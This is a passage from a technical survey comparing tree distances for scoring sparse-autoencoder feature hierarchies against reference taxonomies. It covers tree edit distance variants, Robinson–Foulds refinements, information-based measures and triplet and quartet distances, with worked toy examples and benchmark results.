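Instead of deleting unmatched nodes before the comparison, a metric can charge for them. Tree edit distance is the cost of the cheapest series of edits that turns one tree into another. Biologists use it to compare folded RNA molecules, for example. Bille (2007), in *Pattern Matching in Trees and Strings*, allows three edits:

- Relabelling changes the label of a node.
- Deletion removes a node other than the root, and the node's children move up to its parent.
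- Insertion does the reverse. A new node goes in below an existing one and takes over some of its children.

Each edit has a cost. With unit costs, every edit costs 1.

No study of SAEs appears to have reported a tree edit distance. Grandien and colleagues reviewed how earlier papers evaluated feature hierarchies and list no edit distance among the measures. They also note that comparisons with a known hierarchy typically use small synthetic datasets. Other papers test narrower properties. Cao and colleagues report that features with the same parent in a Tree SAE fire together less than 3% of the time. Guo and colleagues edit activations to swap one concept for another, then check which broader categories the SAE detects. On a biology taxonomy, TaxoSAE detected the new concept's intermediate category every time and its top-level category 93.2% of the time, compared with 66.2% and 44.6% for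 the Hybrid SAE baseline. Neither test measures how far a whole hierarchy is from a reference, so we have to work out from the definition how edit distance would affect a dictionary's score.

### Edits as a mapping

The order of the edits doesn't matter, only which nodes survive them. Bille therefore restates the problem as a search for a mapping $M$, a set of pairs that each join a node of tree $T_1$ to a node of tree $T_2$. No node may appear in two pairs. For any two pairs $(v_1,w_1)$ and $(v_2,w_2)$, $v_1$ must be an ancestor of $v_2$ exactly when $w_1$ is an ancestor of $w_2$. If the trees have a left-to-right order, the pairs must preserve that too. The cost of a mapping is

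$$\text{cost}(M)=\underbrace{\sum_{v\text{ unpaired}}\gamma(v\to\lambda)}_{\text{deletions}}+\underbrace{\sum_{w\text{ unpaired}}\gamma(\lambda\to w)}_{\text{insertions}}+\underbrace{\sum_{(v,w)\in M}\gamma(v\to w)}_{\text{relabellings}}$$

where $\gamma$ is the cost of a single edit and $\lambda$ stands for "no node". The cheapest mapping costs exactly as much as the cheapest series of edits, provided that the edit costs themselves behave like distances (for example, relabelling dog as cat costs the same as cat as dog).

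Each feature gets its label when it is matched to a concept, before the edit mapping pairs nodes between the two trees. The mapping can still pair nodes with different labels, which adds to the distance, or leave nodes with the same label unpaired because pairing them would conflict with how their ancestors are paired.

With unit costs the formula reduces to

$$d=n_1+n_2-2|M|+r$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of nodes and $r$ is the number of pairs whose labels differ.

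All seven nodes in dictionary A pair with the nodes of the same name in R, so the distance is 10 + 7 − 14 = 3. The three edits delete bird, mammal and carnivore from R. For B, the two duck nodes cannot pair if the bird and mammal nodes do, because bird is an ancestor of duck in R but not in B. That leaves nine pairs, so the distance is 10 + 10 − 18 = 2. The two edits delete duck and then insert it under mammal.

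We first have to turn C into a tree. If we drop the links from "pet" to dog and cat, "pet" becomes a childless node under animal. All ten nodes of R then pair with nodes of C, and the distance is 10 + 13 − 20 = 3. Keeping the links from "pet" and dropping others instead would give a different distance.

These edit counts are the minimum possible. A and C each differ from R by three in number of nodes, and one edit changes that number by at most one. B has the same set of labels as R but a different shape, and no single edit can produce that difference.

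| Dictionary | Edits from R | Distance | Nodes in both trees | Distance ÷ nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | delete bird, mammal, carnivore | 3 | 17 | 0.18 |
| B | delete duck, reinsert it | 2 | 20 | 0.10 |
| C, links from "pet" dropped | insert pet, leashed dog, sleeping dog | 3 | 23 | 0.13 |

B is closest to R whether or not we divide the edit distance by the number of nodes, although it is the only one of the three with a false edge. A and C are each three edits from R, but C is closer after we divide because its edits are divided by a larger number of nodes.

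### The algorithm for ordered trees

Trying every mapping would take far too long for all but tiny trees. For trees whose siblings have a fixed order, Kaizhong Zhang and Dennis Shasha published a much faster method in 1989. It works on forests, meaning rows of trees side by side, and looks only at the rightmost root of each. Call these $v$ in forest $F$ and $w$ in forest $G$. Then

$$\delta(F,G)=\min\begin{cases}\delta(F-v,\,G)+\gamma(v\to\lambda)\\ \delta(F,\,G-w)+\gamma(\lambda\to w)\\ \delta(F(v),\,G(w))+\delta(F-T(v),\,G-T(w))+\gamma(v\to w)\end{cases}$$

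Here $F-v$ is the forest $F after deleting $v$, $T(v)$ is the subtree rooted at $v$, and $F(v)$ is the forest left after removing $v$ from $T(v)$. The distance between two empty forests is zero. If only one forest is empty, each node in the other requires one deletion or insertion.

The first two lines cover the cases where $v$ or $w$ has no partner. If both have partners, they must be paired with each other. Because $v$ and $w$ are the rightmost roots of their forests, any other pairing would break the rules on order and ancestry. The problem then splits into two smaller ones, one for the nodes below the pair and one for the nodes to its left.

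On R and A, with siblings in the order listed in the worked example, the two animal nodes pair first. The rightmost roots are then mammal in R and whale in A. The minimum-distance choice is to delete mammal, which makes whale a root in R so that it can pair with whale in A. The next rightmost roots are carnivore and cat, and deleting carnivore lets cat and dog pair with their counterparts. Deleting bird lets the last three leaves pair, bringing the total to three deletions.

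The same small forests keep recurring, so the algorithm stores each answer. It also starts afresh only at "keyroots", which are the root and every node with a left sibling. R and A have six each, so there are 36 pairs of starting points instead of 70. Bille gives the running time as

$$O\big(|T_1|\,|T_2|\,\min(D_1,L_1)\,\min(D_2,L_2)\big)$$

where $D$ is a tree's depth and $L$ its number of leaves. In the worst case this grows with the fourth power of tree size, and *Revisiting the tree edit distance and its backtracing* (2018) gives a tree shape that reaches it.

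Later algorithms are faster in the worst case. *An O(n^3)-Time Algorithm for Tree Edit Distance* reduced the exponent to 3, and Ghafoor and Akutsu (2025), in *Designing ReLU Generative Networks to Enumerate Trees*, list a recent method with an exponent of about 2.69 for unit costs. An exponent substantially below 3 is unlikely when costs vary from node to node, according to *Breaking the Cubic Barrier for (Unweighted) Tree Edit Distance* (2021).

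These improvements matter less for feature hierarchies, which tend to be shallow. The 1989 algorithm takes on the order of 620 million steps (16,000 × 1,000 × 3 × 13) to compare a tree of 16,000 features and depth 3 with a taxonomy of 1,000 nodes and depth 13, which an ordinary computer can manage.

### Features have no left and right

The bigger difficulty is that siblings in a feature hierarchy have no natural order. In one branch of the HSAE that Luo and colleagues trained, a feature for scientific disciplines has two children. Feature 12268 fires on words containing "science" or "scientists", and feature 12975 fires on names such as "biology" and "physics". Feature 12268 comes first only because of how the software numbered them.

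An ordered distance would count such accidents as differences. If a copy of R lists mammal before bird, the ordered distance between the two trees is 8, because matching them requires deleting bird and its three species and inserting them again on the other side. That is more than the distance from R to any of the three dictionaries, even though the copy means the same thing as R.

Sorting siblings alphabetically in both trees fixes this case but not others. After sorting, R lists its birds before its mammals, while A mixes all six species together, and A's distance rises from 3 to 7. Sorting A's siblings in the order they appear in R brings the distance back to 3. In general, though, any sibling order gives only an upper bound on the unordered distance.

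Computing the unordered distance is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the trees. The proof described in Bille's survey uses Exact Cover by 3-Sets, the problem of deciding whether some of the sets in a collection of three-element sets together contain every element exactly once. Any instance of this problem can be translated into a pair of trees, so a fast algorithm for the distance would also solve the problem. The distance remains NP-hard to compute even if no node has more than two children and there are only two labels. Unless P = NP, there is also no fast method for getting arbitrarily close to the true distance.

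Those proofs rely on many nodes sharing a label. After a one-to-one matching, each concept appears once, so there are far fewer sensible pairings. That should help in practice, but it doesn't guarantee a fast exact algorithm.

The distance can still be computed exactly for small trees. The running time of one exact method in Bille's survey includes the factor $L!\,3^L$, where $L$ is the number of leaves in one of the trees. This factor is about 525,000 for the six leaves of R and about $8\times10^{27}$ for twenty leaves.

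A search that discards bad options early does better. Paaßen (2021), in *An A\*-algorithm for the Unordered Tree Edit Distance with Custom Costs*, builds the mapping one node at a time and always extends the partial mapping with the lowest lower bound on its final cost. One way to compute this bound is to ignore ancestry and match the remaining nodes with the Hungarian algorithm. A comparison took 7 to 11 milliseconds on molecules averaging 9 nodes, and roughly 70 to 550 milliseconds on molecules averaging 14 nodes, depending on the bound and the edit costs. At that rate of growth, exact search is feasible for a hand-picked branch of a dictionary but probably not for the whole dictionary.

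### Restricted versions and what they do to A

The usual solution is to allow fewer mappings. In the constrained edit distance, which Kaizhong Zhang introduced in the 1990s, separate subtrees must map to separate subtrees. In Paaßen's formulation, deleting a node requires deleting either all of its siblings or all but one of its children. Computing this distance takes polynomial time even when siblings are unordered.

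To test whether the restriction does any harm, Paaßen predicted each molecule's chemical stability from its five nearest neighbours under each distance. With unit costs, the average error was 1.33 for the unordered distance, 1.31 for the constrained one and 1.36 for the ordered one. These differences are negligible given standard deviations of around 0.85.

But it does much worse on dictionaries with missing levels. Turning R into A requires deleting bird while keeping its three children and some nodes under its sibling mammal, which the rule forbids. The permitted mapping with the fewest edits keeps only animal and the three birds. It deletes the other six nodes of R and reinserts dog, cat and whale, for a total of 9 edits instead of 3.

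A stricter version, due to Stanley Selkow, allows insertions and deletions only at the leaves, so an inner node can be deleted only after all its descendants. The shortest edit sequence to A deletes the three birds and relabels bird as one of A's species, which takes 4 edits. It then deletes mammal's four descendants and relabels mammal as another species, which takes 5 more. Inserting the four species still missing brings the total to 13.

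| Unit-cost distance from R | A | B | C, links from "pet" dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unordered, no restriction | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Constrained | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| Edits at leaves only | 13 | 2 | 3 |

B and C need edits only at leaves, so their distances don't change. A was tied with C but is now more than four times as far from R as C is. We should expect real dictionaries to have missing intermediate levels, so an edit distance for an SAE would mean little without stating which version was used.

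### What the costs decide

With unit costs, tree edit distance can fail to penalize a wrong extra feature. If a dictionary lacks whale but otherwise matches the reference, the distance is 1. Adding a "sofa" feature under mammal leaves the distance at 1, because relabelling whale as sofa costs the same as deleting whale. Raising the relabelling cost to 2, the combined cost of a deletion and an insertion, ensures that the extra feature increases the distance.

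A more flexible option is to grade the cost by similarity, which also gives partial matches partial credit. For SAE features, one natural choice is 1 minus the overlap between two nodes' leaves, where overlap is the number of leaves they share divided by the number that either covers. B's mammal feature shares three of four leaves with the reference concept, so pairing them costs 0.25. Its bird feature shares two of three, so that pairing costs 0.33. These costs raise B's distance from 2 to 2.58, or 0.129 when divided by 20 nodes. C's figure is 0.130, so B's lead nearly disappears. However, the misplaced duck now counts twice, once as a move and again in the leaves its old and new parents cover.

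Comparing nodes by name avoids the double counting but misses partial matches that the name doesn't reflect. An "animal-except-dog" feature labelled "animal" adds nothing to the distance under name similarity but adds 0.17 under overlap, because it covers five of R's six leaves.

Unit costs have a much larger effect on unmatched features. Even if the 131,072 features of Peng and colleagues' largest dictionary formed a tree with all 499 species categories in the right place, the distance would be at least 130,573. Their 512-feature dictionary would be at most 1,011 away even if it contained none of the categories, because deleting all 512 features and inserting all 499 categories takes 1,011 edits. Dividing by the total number of nodes in both trees reverses the order but hardly helps, since the large dictionary with every category in place still scores 0.992 on a scale where 1 is the worst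 score.

Letting extra features add nothing to the distance would solve this, and C would then have a distance of zero. But the metric would not penalize larger dictionaries, which are more likely to contain each concept by chance. A small penalty, such as 0.1 per extra feature, is a compromise, though it is hard to justify 0.1 over 0.01.

Differences in depth add little to the unrestricted distance. Deleting mammal adds 1 whether it has three species below it or five thousand. Moving a subtree is more complicated. Suppose a dictionary puts carnivore, with dog and cat below it, under bird instead of mammal. Deleting and reinserting the three nodes would take six edits, but deleting bird and mammal and then inserting both again around the right children takes four. Four edits would still be enough if carnivore had a hundred species below it. If only leaves could be edited, moving that larger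 subtree would take 202 edits, two for each of its 101 nodes.

Distance moved doesn't count at all. Duck costs 2 under mammal, and it would cost 2 under carnivore or whale as well.

### Edit distance on taxonomies written by language models

The closest large test of these ideas uses taxonomies written by language models, whose labels also differ from the reference. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) contains 72 survey articles about language models, each with a taxonomy by its expert authors, and 3,815 papers that the surveys cite. In one setting, a model receives the papers from a survey and has to arrange them into a taxonomy.

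The benchmark's edit distance ignores sibling order and compares labels by meaning. For a node $u$ in one tree and $v$ in the other,

$$D(u,v)=1-\max\big(0,\cos(e(u),e(v))\big)+\text{MatchCost}\big(Ch(u),Ch(v)\big)$$

where $e$ turns a label into a vector and $Ch$ gives a node's children. MatchCost pairs up the children as cheaply as possible with the Hungarian algorithm, applying $D$ again to each pair. Each leftover child costs as many points as there are nodes in its subtree. The value of $D$ at the two roots is the score, US-TED, and dividing it by the total number of nodes gives US-NTED. In effect, this is the version with edits only at leaves, plus graded relabelling. The choice of text encoder made little difference: three encoders of very different sizes ranked seven research agents identically on US-TED.

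Across 16 model configurations, US-NTED ranged from 73.8% to 79.3%, where lower is better. Two human annotators did the same task for ten of the surveys. Their taxonomies were on average 29.8% away from the experts' and 32.0% away from each other, while the models averaged 77.0% on those surveys. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models are worse at the task and that subjective preference doesn't fully explain the gap.

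Depth probably explains part of the gap, though. The expert taxonomies have 4.86 levels on average and the annotators' have 4.65, but the model configurations average only 2.99 to 3.97. Dictionary A is also shallow, and although every edge in it is true, it would score 13/17, or 76%, if no two different labels counted as similar. That is in the middle of the models' range. The configuration with the best US-NTED, GPT-5.6-sol at high reasoning effort, also built the deepest trees, but it was the worst of the 16 at grouping papers as the experts did. It used twice as many categories as the experts, which also increases the number that US-TED is divided by.

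The second measure, Sem-Path, follows each paper up to the root and compares the labels on the way. Let $S$ be the shorter of the two lists of ancestors, with $m$ labels, and $\hat{S}$ the longer, with $n$. Then

$$J=\min_f\sum_{i=1}^{m}\delta\big(s_i,\hat{s}_{f(i)}\big)+\lambda(n-m),\qquad \text{Sem-Path}=\text{average of }\frac{1}{1+J}$$

where $f$ matches the labels in order, $\delta$ is the same graded relabelling cost as before, and each leftover ancestor costs $\lambda=1$. Higher scores are better.

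To apply this to the worked example, we treat the six species as the papers and count labels as either identical or unrelated. In A, the four species missing one ancestor score 1/2 each, and dog and cat, which are missing two, score 1/3 each, for an average of 0.44. In B, only duck is wrong, and the average is 0.92. C scores 1.00 because its extra features do not change the path to any species once the links from "pet" are removed. Sem-Path therefore ranks C first, whereas the unit-cost edit distance ranks B first.

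Sem-Path was hard to interpret on real taxonomies. All 16 configurations scored between 28.1% and 30.0%. A taxonomy that put every paper in a single category scored 27.5%, so the models seemed barely better than no organisation. The human annotators averaged 53.9%. Depth again accounted for much of the models' low scores, since each missing level adds 1 to $J$. When Zhang and colleagues collapsed the expert trees to the depth of each model's tree, the models' scores rose to between 32% and 42%. On the ten shared surveys, the humans still scored 13 points higher than the model with the best paper groupings.

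When told to build a deeper taxonomy of about five levels, GPT-5 matched the experts' average depth exactly, but its Sem-Path score fell by 2.8 points and two-thirds of its categories contained only one paper.

As a final check, the researchers randomly shuffled the papers among the categories of the expert taxonomies. The shuffled taxonomies still scored 49.5%, far above any model and almost as high as the 50.6% agreement between the two annotators. Most of the score evidently comes from having the right category names at the right depth, not from putting papers in the right categories. An SAE study that used Sem-Path would need the same two baselines, a flat hierarchy and a shuffled one. For R, dictionary A already is the flat baseline, so a score of 0.44 would be no evidence of learned structure.

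## Robinson–Foulds distance and its refinements

Robinson–Foulds (RF) distance compares two trees by the groups of leaves they form, whereas tree edit distance compares them node by node. David Robinson and Leslie Foulds introduced RF distance in 1981 for evolutionary trees, and Böcker, Canzar and Klau (2013), in *The generalized Robinson-Foulds metric*, call it arguably the most widely used measure of similarity between such trees.

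The cluster of a node is the set of leaves below it. Single leaves and the set of all leaves appear in every tree with the same leaves, so RF leaves out these trivial clusters. If $\mathcal{C}(T)$ is the set of remaining clusters in tree $T$, then

$$d_{RF}(T_1,T_2)=|\mathcal{C}(T_1)\setminus\mathcal{C}(T_2)|+|\mathcal{C}(T_2)\setminus\mathcal{C}(T_1)|$$

which is the number of clusters found in one tree and not in the other.

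The reference tree R has three clusters: bird (robin, owl, duck), mammal (dog, cat, whale) and carnivore (dog, cat). Dictionary A has no intermediate clusters, so its distance from R is 3. In B, the bird feature covers only robin and owl, and the mammal feature covers duck as well as the three mammals. Neither cluster is in R, and R's bird and mammal clusters are not in B, so the distance is 4. RF therefore ranks A above B, even though B misplaces only duck. Unrestricted edit distance ranks B above A.

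RF avoids two difficulties of edit distance. Sibling order doesn't matter, because clusters are sets, and computing RF takes time proportional to the number of leaves (Collienne and Matsen, 2026, *Tree rearrangement graphs admit paths of decreasing Robinson-Foulds distance*). None of the SAE studies discussed so far reports an RF distance, so the scores for A, B and C again follow from the definition alone.

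### Pruning to the same leaves

RF assumes that both trees have the same leaves and that their inner nodes have no labels. This suits evolutionary trees, where the leaves are known species and the inner nodes are hypothetical ancestors. In a feature hierarchy, the inner nodes are also features, with labels and firing patterns that RF does not use. If a copy of R had the labels "bird" and "mammal" swapped, its distance from R would still be zero. *A generalized Robinson-Foulds distance for labeled trees* (Briand, Dessimoz and colleagues, 2020) extends the distance to trees with labelled inner nodes. A simpler safeguard is to report, alongside the RF distance, how well each inner feature detects its concept.

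To give both hierarchies the same leaves, the evaluator chooses which reference concepts count as leaves and keeps those with a matching feature. The evaluator then lists the kept leaves at or below each node in either hierarchy, discarding empty sets, trivial clusters and duplicates.

Treating dog as a leaf removes "leashed dog" and "sleeping dog" from C, and "pet" and carnivore count as one cluster. C then has the same three clusters as R, so its distance is 0. The score does not reflect that dog and cat each have two parents.

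Most unmatched features add nothing to the distance under this procedure, which is a large advantage over unit-cost edit distance for a dictionary with 131,072 features. The exceptions sit above several matched leaves. For example, if C also had a feature for things that live in water, above duck and whale, that feature would add a cluster that R lacks and raise the distance to 1.

Unmatched leaves are a more serious problem, because pruning them can improve the score when a feature fails to match. Suppose B's duck feature falls just short of the F1 cutoff for a match. Pruning duck from both trees makes B identical to R, and the distance drops from 4 to 0. At the extreme, a dictionary with only two matched leaves gets a perfect score, because the pruned trees have no non-trivial clusters to compare.

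One remedy is to compare the dictionaries only on the leaves they have all matched, and to report the number of those leaves. Peng and colleagues similarly report recovered categories as both counts and proportions. Another remedy is to attach each missing leaf directly to the root. B without its duck feature would then be at distance 2 from R, because it lacks R's bird cluster and has an extra cluster of robin and owl.

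### What to divide by

Larger trees have more clusters that can differ, so researchers usually normalise the distance. Dividing by the total number of clusters in both trees gives 3/3 = 1 for A, 4/6 = 0.67 for B and 0/6 = 0 for C. Normalising reverses the order of A and B.

The reason is easier to see if we treat R's clusters as the correct answers and a dictionary's clusters as guesses. If TP is the number of shared clusters, FP the number only in the dictionary and FN the number only in R, then

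$$\frac{d_{RF}}{|\mathcal{C}(T_1)|+|\mathcal{C}(T_2)|}=\frac{FP+FN}{2\,TP+FP+FN}=1-F_1$$

*Spectral cluster supertree*, a paper on merging evolutionary trees, also relates rooted RF to an F1 score. Tree A has no nontrivial clusters, so its F1 is 0. Tree B has three, one of which is among the three in R, so its precision and recall are both 1/3, and so is its F1.

Some papers divide instead by the largest possible distance between two binary trees, in which every inner node has exactly two children. For rooted trees with $n$ leaves this is $2(n-2)$, or 8 in the worked example. A then scores 0.38 and B 0.50, which puts A ahead again. Either dictionary can therefore rank first on "normalised RF distance", depending on the divisor.

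Without normalisation, a flat hierarchy is hard to beat. Its distance is the number of clusters in the reference. Each cluster that a dictionary adds lowers the distance by 1 if it exactly matches a reference cluster and raises it by 1 otherwise. A dictionary therefore beats the flat baseline only if more than half of its clusters are in the reference. B does not, because only one of its three clusters is.

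The divisor also affects how to read published scores. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Morphology-Aware Multimodal Representation Learning for Insect Phylogenetic Reconstruction*, ran a test close to the one SAE researchers would need. They built a tree of 44 beetle genera from image models' internal representations of photographs and compared it with a reference evolutionary tree. They used the unrooted form of RF, which compares splits instead of clusters. A split is the division of the leaves into two groups made by cutting one inner branch. Two unrooted binary trees can differ by at most $2n-6$ splits, which is 82 here.

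BEiT v2's tree shared no splits with the reference but scored 0.915 instead of 1. The scores imply that the two trees had 75 splits in total, not the 82 used as the divisor, so at least one tree must have contained unresolved nodes, which branch into three or more groups. The best model, fine-tuned on images and written descriptions, shared 11 splits and scored 0.646. Dividing by 75 instead would give 0.707.

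Each additional shared split lowered the score by only 0.024. Fine-tuning on images alone gained about one shared split over the original model's median, well within the variation between that model's runs. Adding text gained two more shared splits.

### One misplaced leaf

Böcker and colleagues illustrate RF's best-known weakness with two trees of ten leaves. In the first, leaves 1 and 2 form a pair and leaves 3 to 10 join one at a time, in order, so the clusters are {1,2}, {1,2,3} and so on up to {1,…,9}. The second tree is the same except that leaf 1 has moved to the far end, next to leaf 10, so the clusters are {2,3}, {2,3,4} and so on up to {2,…,9}, plus {1,10}.

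All eight clusters of the original tree contain leaf 1 but not leaf 10, and no cluster of the altered tree does, so the trees share no clusters. The distance is therefore 16, the maximum for ten leaves, even though removing leaf 1 would make the trees identical.

Moving a leaf changes every cluster on the path between its old and new positions, up to but not including their lowest common ancestor. The effect could be large with a deep reference such as WordNet, where twelve nodes lie between the root and dog on the longer path. In a tree that kept only that path, a dictionary whose one mistake was to put dog directly under the root could lose twelve correct clusters and gain twelve wrong ones, giving an RF distance of up to 24, compared with an edit distance of 2.

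Some sensitivity to the length of a move is useful. The RF distance is 2 when duck is placed directly under animal, 4 under mammal and 6 under carnivore, which is a sensible order, while edit distance is 2 in each case. However, RF counts a cluster with one wrong leaf in a thousand as a complete mismatch, just like a cluster with no correct leaves. It can also be smaller for a larger error. Moving dog alone from carnivore to bird gives a distance of 5, but moving the whole carnivore branch, with both dog and cat, gives only 3 because the carnivore cluster stays intact.

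### Partial credit for similar clusters

Böcker and colleagues' generalised distance pairs up clusters from the two trees and charges each pair according to how much the clusters differ. The version closest to RF measures similarity by Jaccard overlap, the same leaf overlap that graded relabelling costs in edit distance:

$$d=\sum_{(Y,Y')\in M}\left(2-2\left(\frac{|Y\cap Y'|}{|Y\cup Y'|}\right)^{k}\right)+u$$

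Here $M$ is the set of pairs, $u$ is the number of unpaired clusters and $k\ge 1$ controls how heavily the distance penalizes imperfect pairs. The distance uses the pairing with the lowest total. An identical pair adds 0 to the total, and a pair with no overlap adds 2, the same as leaving both clusters unpaired.

A has no clusters to pair, so its distance stays at 3. With $k=1$, B's clusters pair as follows:

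| Cluster in R | Cluster in B | Overlap | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| robin, owl, duck | robin, owl | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| dog, cat, whale | duck, dog, cat, whale | 3/4 | 0.50 |
| dog, cat | dog, cat | 1 | 0 |

B's total is 1.17, so it now beats A without any normalisation. A flat hierarchy is also easier to beat. A dictionary does so if its clusters overlap with their partners by more than half on average, counting unpaired clusters as zero, and B's average is 0.81.

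Raising $k$ shrinks the credit for near misses. B's distance rises from 1.99 at $k=2$ to 2.97 at $k=4$ and 3.26 at $k=5$, and approaches the plain RF distance of 4 as $k$ grows. At $k=5$, A again scores better than B. In *Generalized Robinson-Foulds distances*, a guide to the TreeDist software package, Smith says that low values of $k$ perform best in theory and practice, and questions whether the exponent is useful at all.

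Böcker and colleagues also require that if one cluster contains another, their partners are nested in the same way, and that if two clusters share no leaves, neither do their partners. Without this rule, the minimum-distance pairing in the ten-leaf example would match {1,2} with {1,10} because both contain leaf 1, although {1,2} lies inside every other cluster of its tree and {1,10} shares no leaves with any other cluster of the altered tree. With the rule and $k=1$, the distance is 4.66, compared with 16 for plain RF.

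The rule makes the problem NP-hard. Böcker and colleagues proved this by translating into a pair of trees a version of the satisfiability problem, which asks whether any assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. In practice, exact answers can often still be computed. When Böcker and colleagues compared 100 evolutionary trees of 150 green algae with one another, they solved 85% of the cases exactly within two minutes of computing time each, and the remaining solutions were close to optimal.

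Dropping the rule leaves an ordinary matching problem, which the Hungarian algorithm solves quickly, but the resulting pairs may conflict. For one pair of algae trees, the distance without the rule was 25.8, against an RF distance of 52, and the pairing contained 91 conflicts. For feature hierarchies, it is reasonable to run the fast version and check for conflicts. If there are none, as with B, the result is also the exact distance under the rule. Shallow dictionaries have few nested clusters, so their pairings may often have no conflicts.

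The matching cluster distance counts leaves instead. For each pair of clusters, it adds the number of leaves that are in one cluster but not the other, and for each unpaired cluster, it adds the cluster's full size. A's distance is then 3 + 3 + 2 = 8, and B's is 2, one for each cluster that gained or lost the duck. This version gives large categories far more weight. A missing mammal feature adds 5,000 to the distance if the reference has 5,000 mammals, whereas the Jaccard version adds 1 for any missing cluster.

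The unrooted counterpart, the matching split distance, counts how many leaves must change sides for two splits to agree. In an example of Smith's, ABCDEF|GHIJ becomes ABCDEIJ|FGH when F, I and J change sides, so the distance between the two splits is 3. Smith notes that the matching split distance is hard to normalise because its maximum is not easy to calculate.

### Measuring overlap in bits

Another family of distances measures how much information two trees have in common. The clustering information distance treats a split as a yes-or-no fact about a randomly chosen leaf. If a share $p$ of the leaves is on one side, the split $S$ carries

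$$h(S)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. The distance pairs splits so that they share as much information as possible, then adds up what they do not share:

$$d=\sum_{S\in T_1}h(S)+\sum_{S'\in T_2}h(S')-2\sum_{(S,S')\in M}I(S,S')$$

where $I(S,S')$ is the mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one split gives about the other.

This distance is defined for unrooted trees, which changes the worked example. Without a root, bird and mammal are two sides of the same split, so R has only two splits. Plain unrooted RF gives A and B the same distance, 2, but clustering information distinguishes them. R's bird–mammal split carries 1 bit and its carnivore split 0.92 bits, so A's distance is 1.92 bits. B has two splits of 0.92 bits each. Its carnivore split matches R's and shares all 0.92 bits, while its other split, robin and owl against the rest, shares 0.46 bits with R's bird–mammal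 split. B's distance is therefore 1.92 + 1.84 − 2 × (0.92 + 0.46) = 1.00 bit.

Phylogenetic information gives a split more weight when fewer of all possible trees contain it. Two splits that cannot occur in the same tree therefore share no phylogenetic information. Smith gives an example in which swapping two distant leaves reduces the shared phylogenetic information to zero, although the trees still share 1.35 bits of clustering information. A third variant, matching split information, uses the most informative split consistent with both members of a pair. For Smith's two ten-leaf splits, this is ABCDE|GH, which contains 3.17 bits.

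Clustering information seems the best suited of these to feature hierarchies, where a few misplaced leaves are likely and should not erase credit for the rest of the tree. But removing the root discards the direction from general to specific. *Robust Analysis of Phylogenetic Tree Space* (Smith, 2021) found that marking the root made no material difference to the results, but those trees were alternative reconstructions of the same evolutionary history. The root matters more in a small hierarchy with only two top-level categories, such as R.

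### Triplets and quartets

The rooted triplet distance is the share of all three-leaf sets that the two trees arrange differently, so it doesn't require pairing clusters. For example, R groups dog with cat and leaves whale outside. R leaves robin, owl and duck unresolved because all three are direct children of bird.

Six leaves form 20 triplets, and R resolves 19 of them. A resolves none, so its distance from R is 19/20. In B, only the ten triplets that contain duck can differ from R, and nine of them do, so B's distance is 9/20. The tenth triplet, duck, dog and cat, is unchanged because both trees group dog with cat. C's distance is 0.

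Each leaf belongs to a fraction $3/n$ of all triplets, so misplacing one leaf can never change the triplet distance as much as it can change RF. In the ten-leaf example, moving leaf 1 changes 36 of the 120 triplets, or 30%. With 1,000 leaves, moving one leaf could change at most 0.3% of the triplets.

The triplet distance weights missing inner nodes unequally. Removing only bird from R changes nine triplets, removing only mammal changes six, and removing only carnivore changes one, whereas the RF distance is 1 in each case. It therefore depends mostly on broad categories and may change very little when there are mistakes among small, specific ones.

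Partial matches between inner nodes get credit automatically, since a mostly correct cluster puts most triplets in the right arrangement. The score also depends on how unmatched leaves are handled. If B had no duck feature, dropping every triplet that contains duck would give a perfect score, while counting those triplets as unresolved would give 9/20, the same as for a misplaced duck.

The distance also depends on how unresolved nodes are scored. All 19 of A's differences are omissions, in which R groups two leaves and A groups none. Six of B's nine are contradictions, such as grouping duck with whale instead of robin. The other three are triplets that only one of the trees resolves. If a contradiction counts as 1 and a triplet resolved in only one tree counts as $p$, the totals are $19p$ for A and $6+3p$ for B. B is closer to R if $p$ is above 3/8, and A is closer if it is below. The standard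 distance sets $p=1$, which gives a missing category the same penalty as a false one.

Quartet distance is the equivalent for unrooted trees, using sets of four leaves. R resolves 12 of the 15 quartets and A resolves none, so A's distance is 12/15. B's distance is 7/15 because B and R differ on seven quartets, each resolved by only one of the two trees. Without a root, B's grouping of duck with the mammals no longer contradicts R.

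| Distance from R | A | B | C, dog as a leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| RF | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| RF ÷ clusters in both trees | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0 |
| RF ÷ maximum for binary trees | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Unrooted RF | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Jaccard version of RF, $k=1$ | 3 | 1.17 | 0 |
| Matching cluster | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Clustering information (bits) | 1.92 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Rooted triplets | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Quartets | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0 |

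Counting every triplet or quartet in a large tree takes a lot of computation, since a tree with a thousand leaves has about 166 million triplets. *Reconstructing Cell Lineage Trees from Phenotypic Features with Metric Learning* (Kuang, Qiu and Kim, 2025) estimates quartet distance from a random sample of quartets, and the same method would work for triplets.

### Evidence on sensitivity

Smith tested how well several distances separate trees that differ by known amounts. Among 100,000 pairs of random trees with 11 leaves, 86,336 had the maximum RF distance, and RF took only six different values. Clustering information distance took 28,939 values and quartet distance took 200, and each reached its maximum only once. So a feature hierarchy with a little real structure could easily get the same RF score as a random one.

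One of Smith's tests resembles ranking dictionaries by quality. Smith corrupts the data behind a known tree by increasing amounts, rebuilds the tree each time, and checks whether its distance from the original grows. With data swapped between leaves, clustering information gave the right order in 941 of 1,000 trials, quartet distance in 809 and RF in 781. With data discarded, the figures were 650, 626 and 410. RF did better than both when a branch moved progressively further. It never put the results in the wrong order, while clustering information did so 8 times out of 545 and quartet distance 94 times. But when Smith compared moves of small and large branches over the same distance, RF failed in all 289 cases.

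Kuang and colleagues trained neural networks to recover the family tree of a worm's cells from gene activity. Compared with a tree built from the raw data, one of their comparison methods reduced the RF distance from the true tree by 18% and the quartet distance by 64%. The best version of their own model also depended on the metric. The version that filters out uninformative genes scored better on RF distance, and the version without the filter scored better on quartet distance. These differences were about as large as the variation between runs, so they are only weak evidence that the metrics really conflict, but a choice between two similar dictionaries could be just as close.

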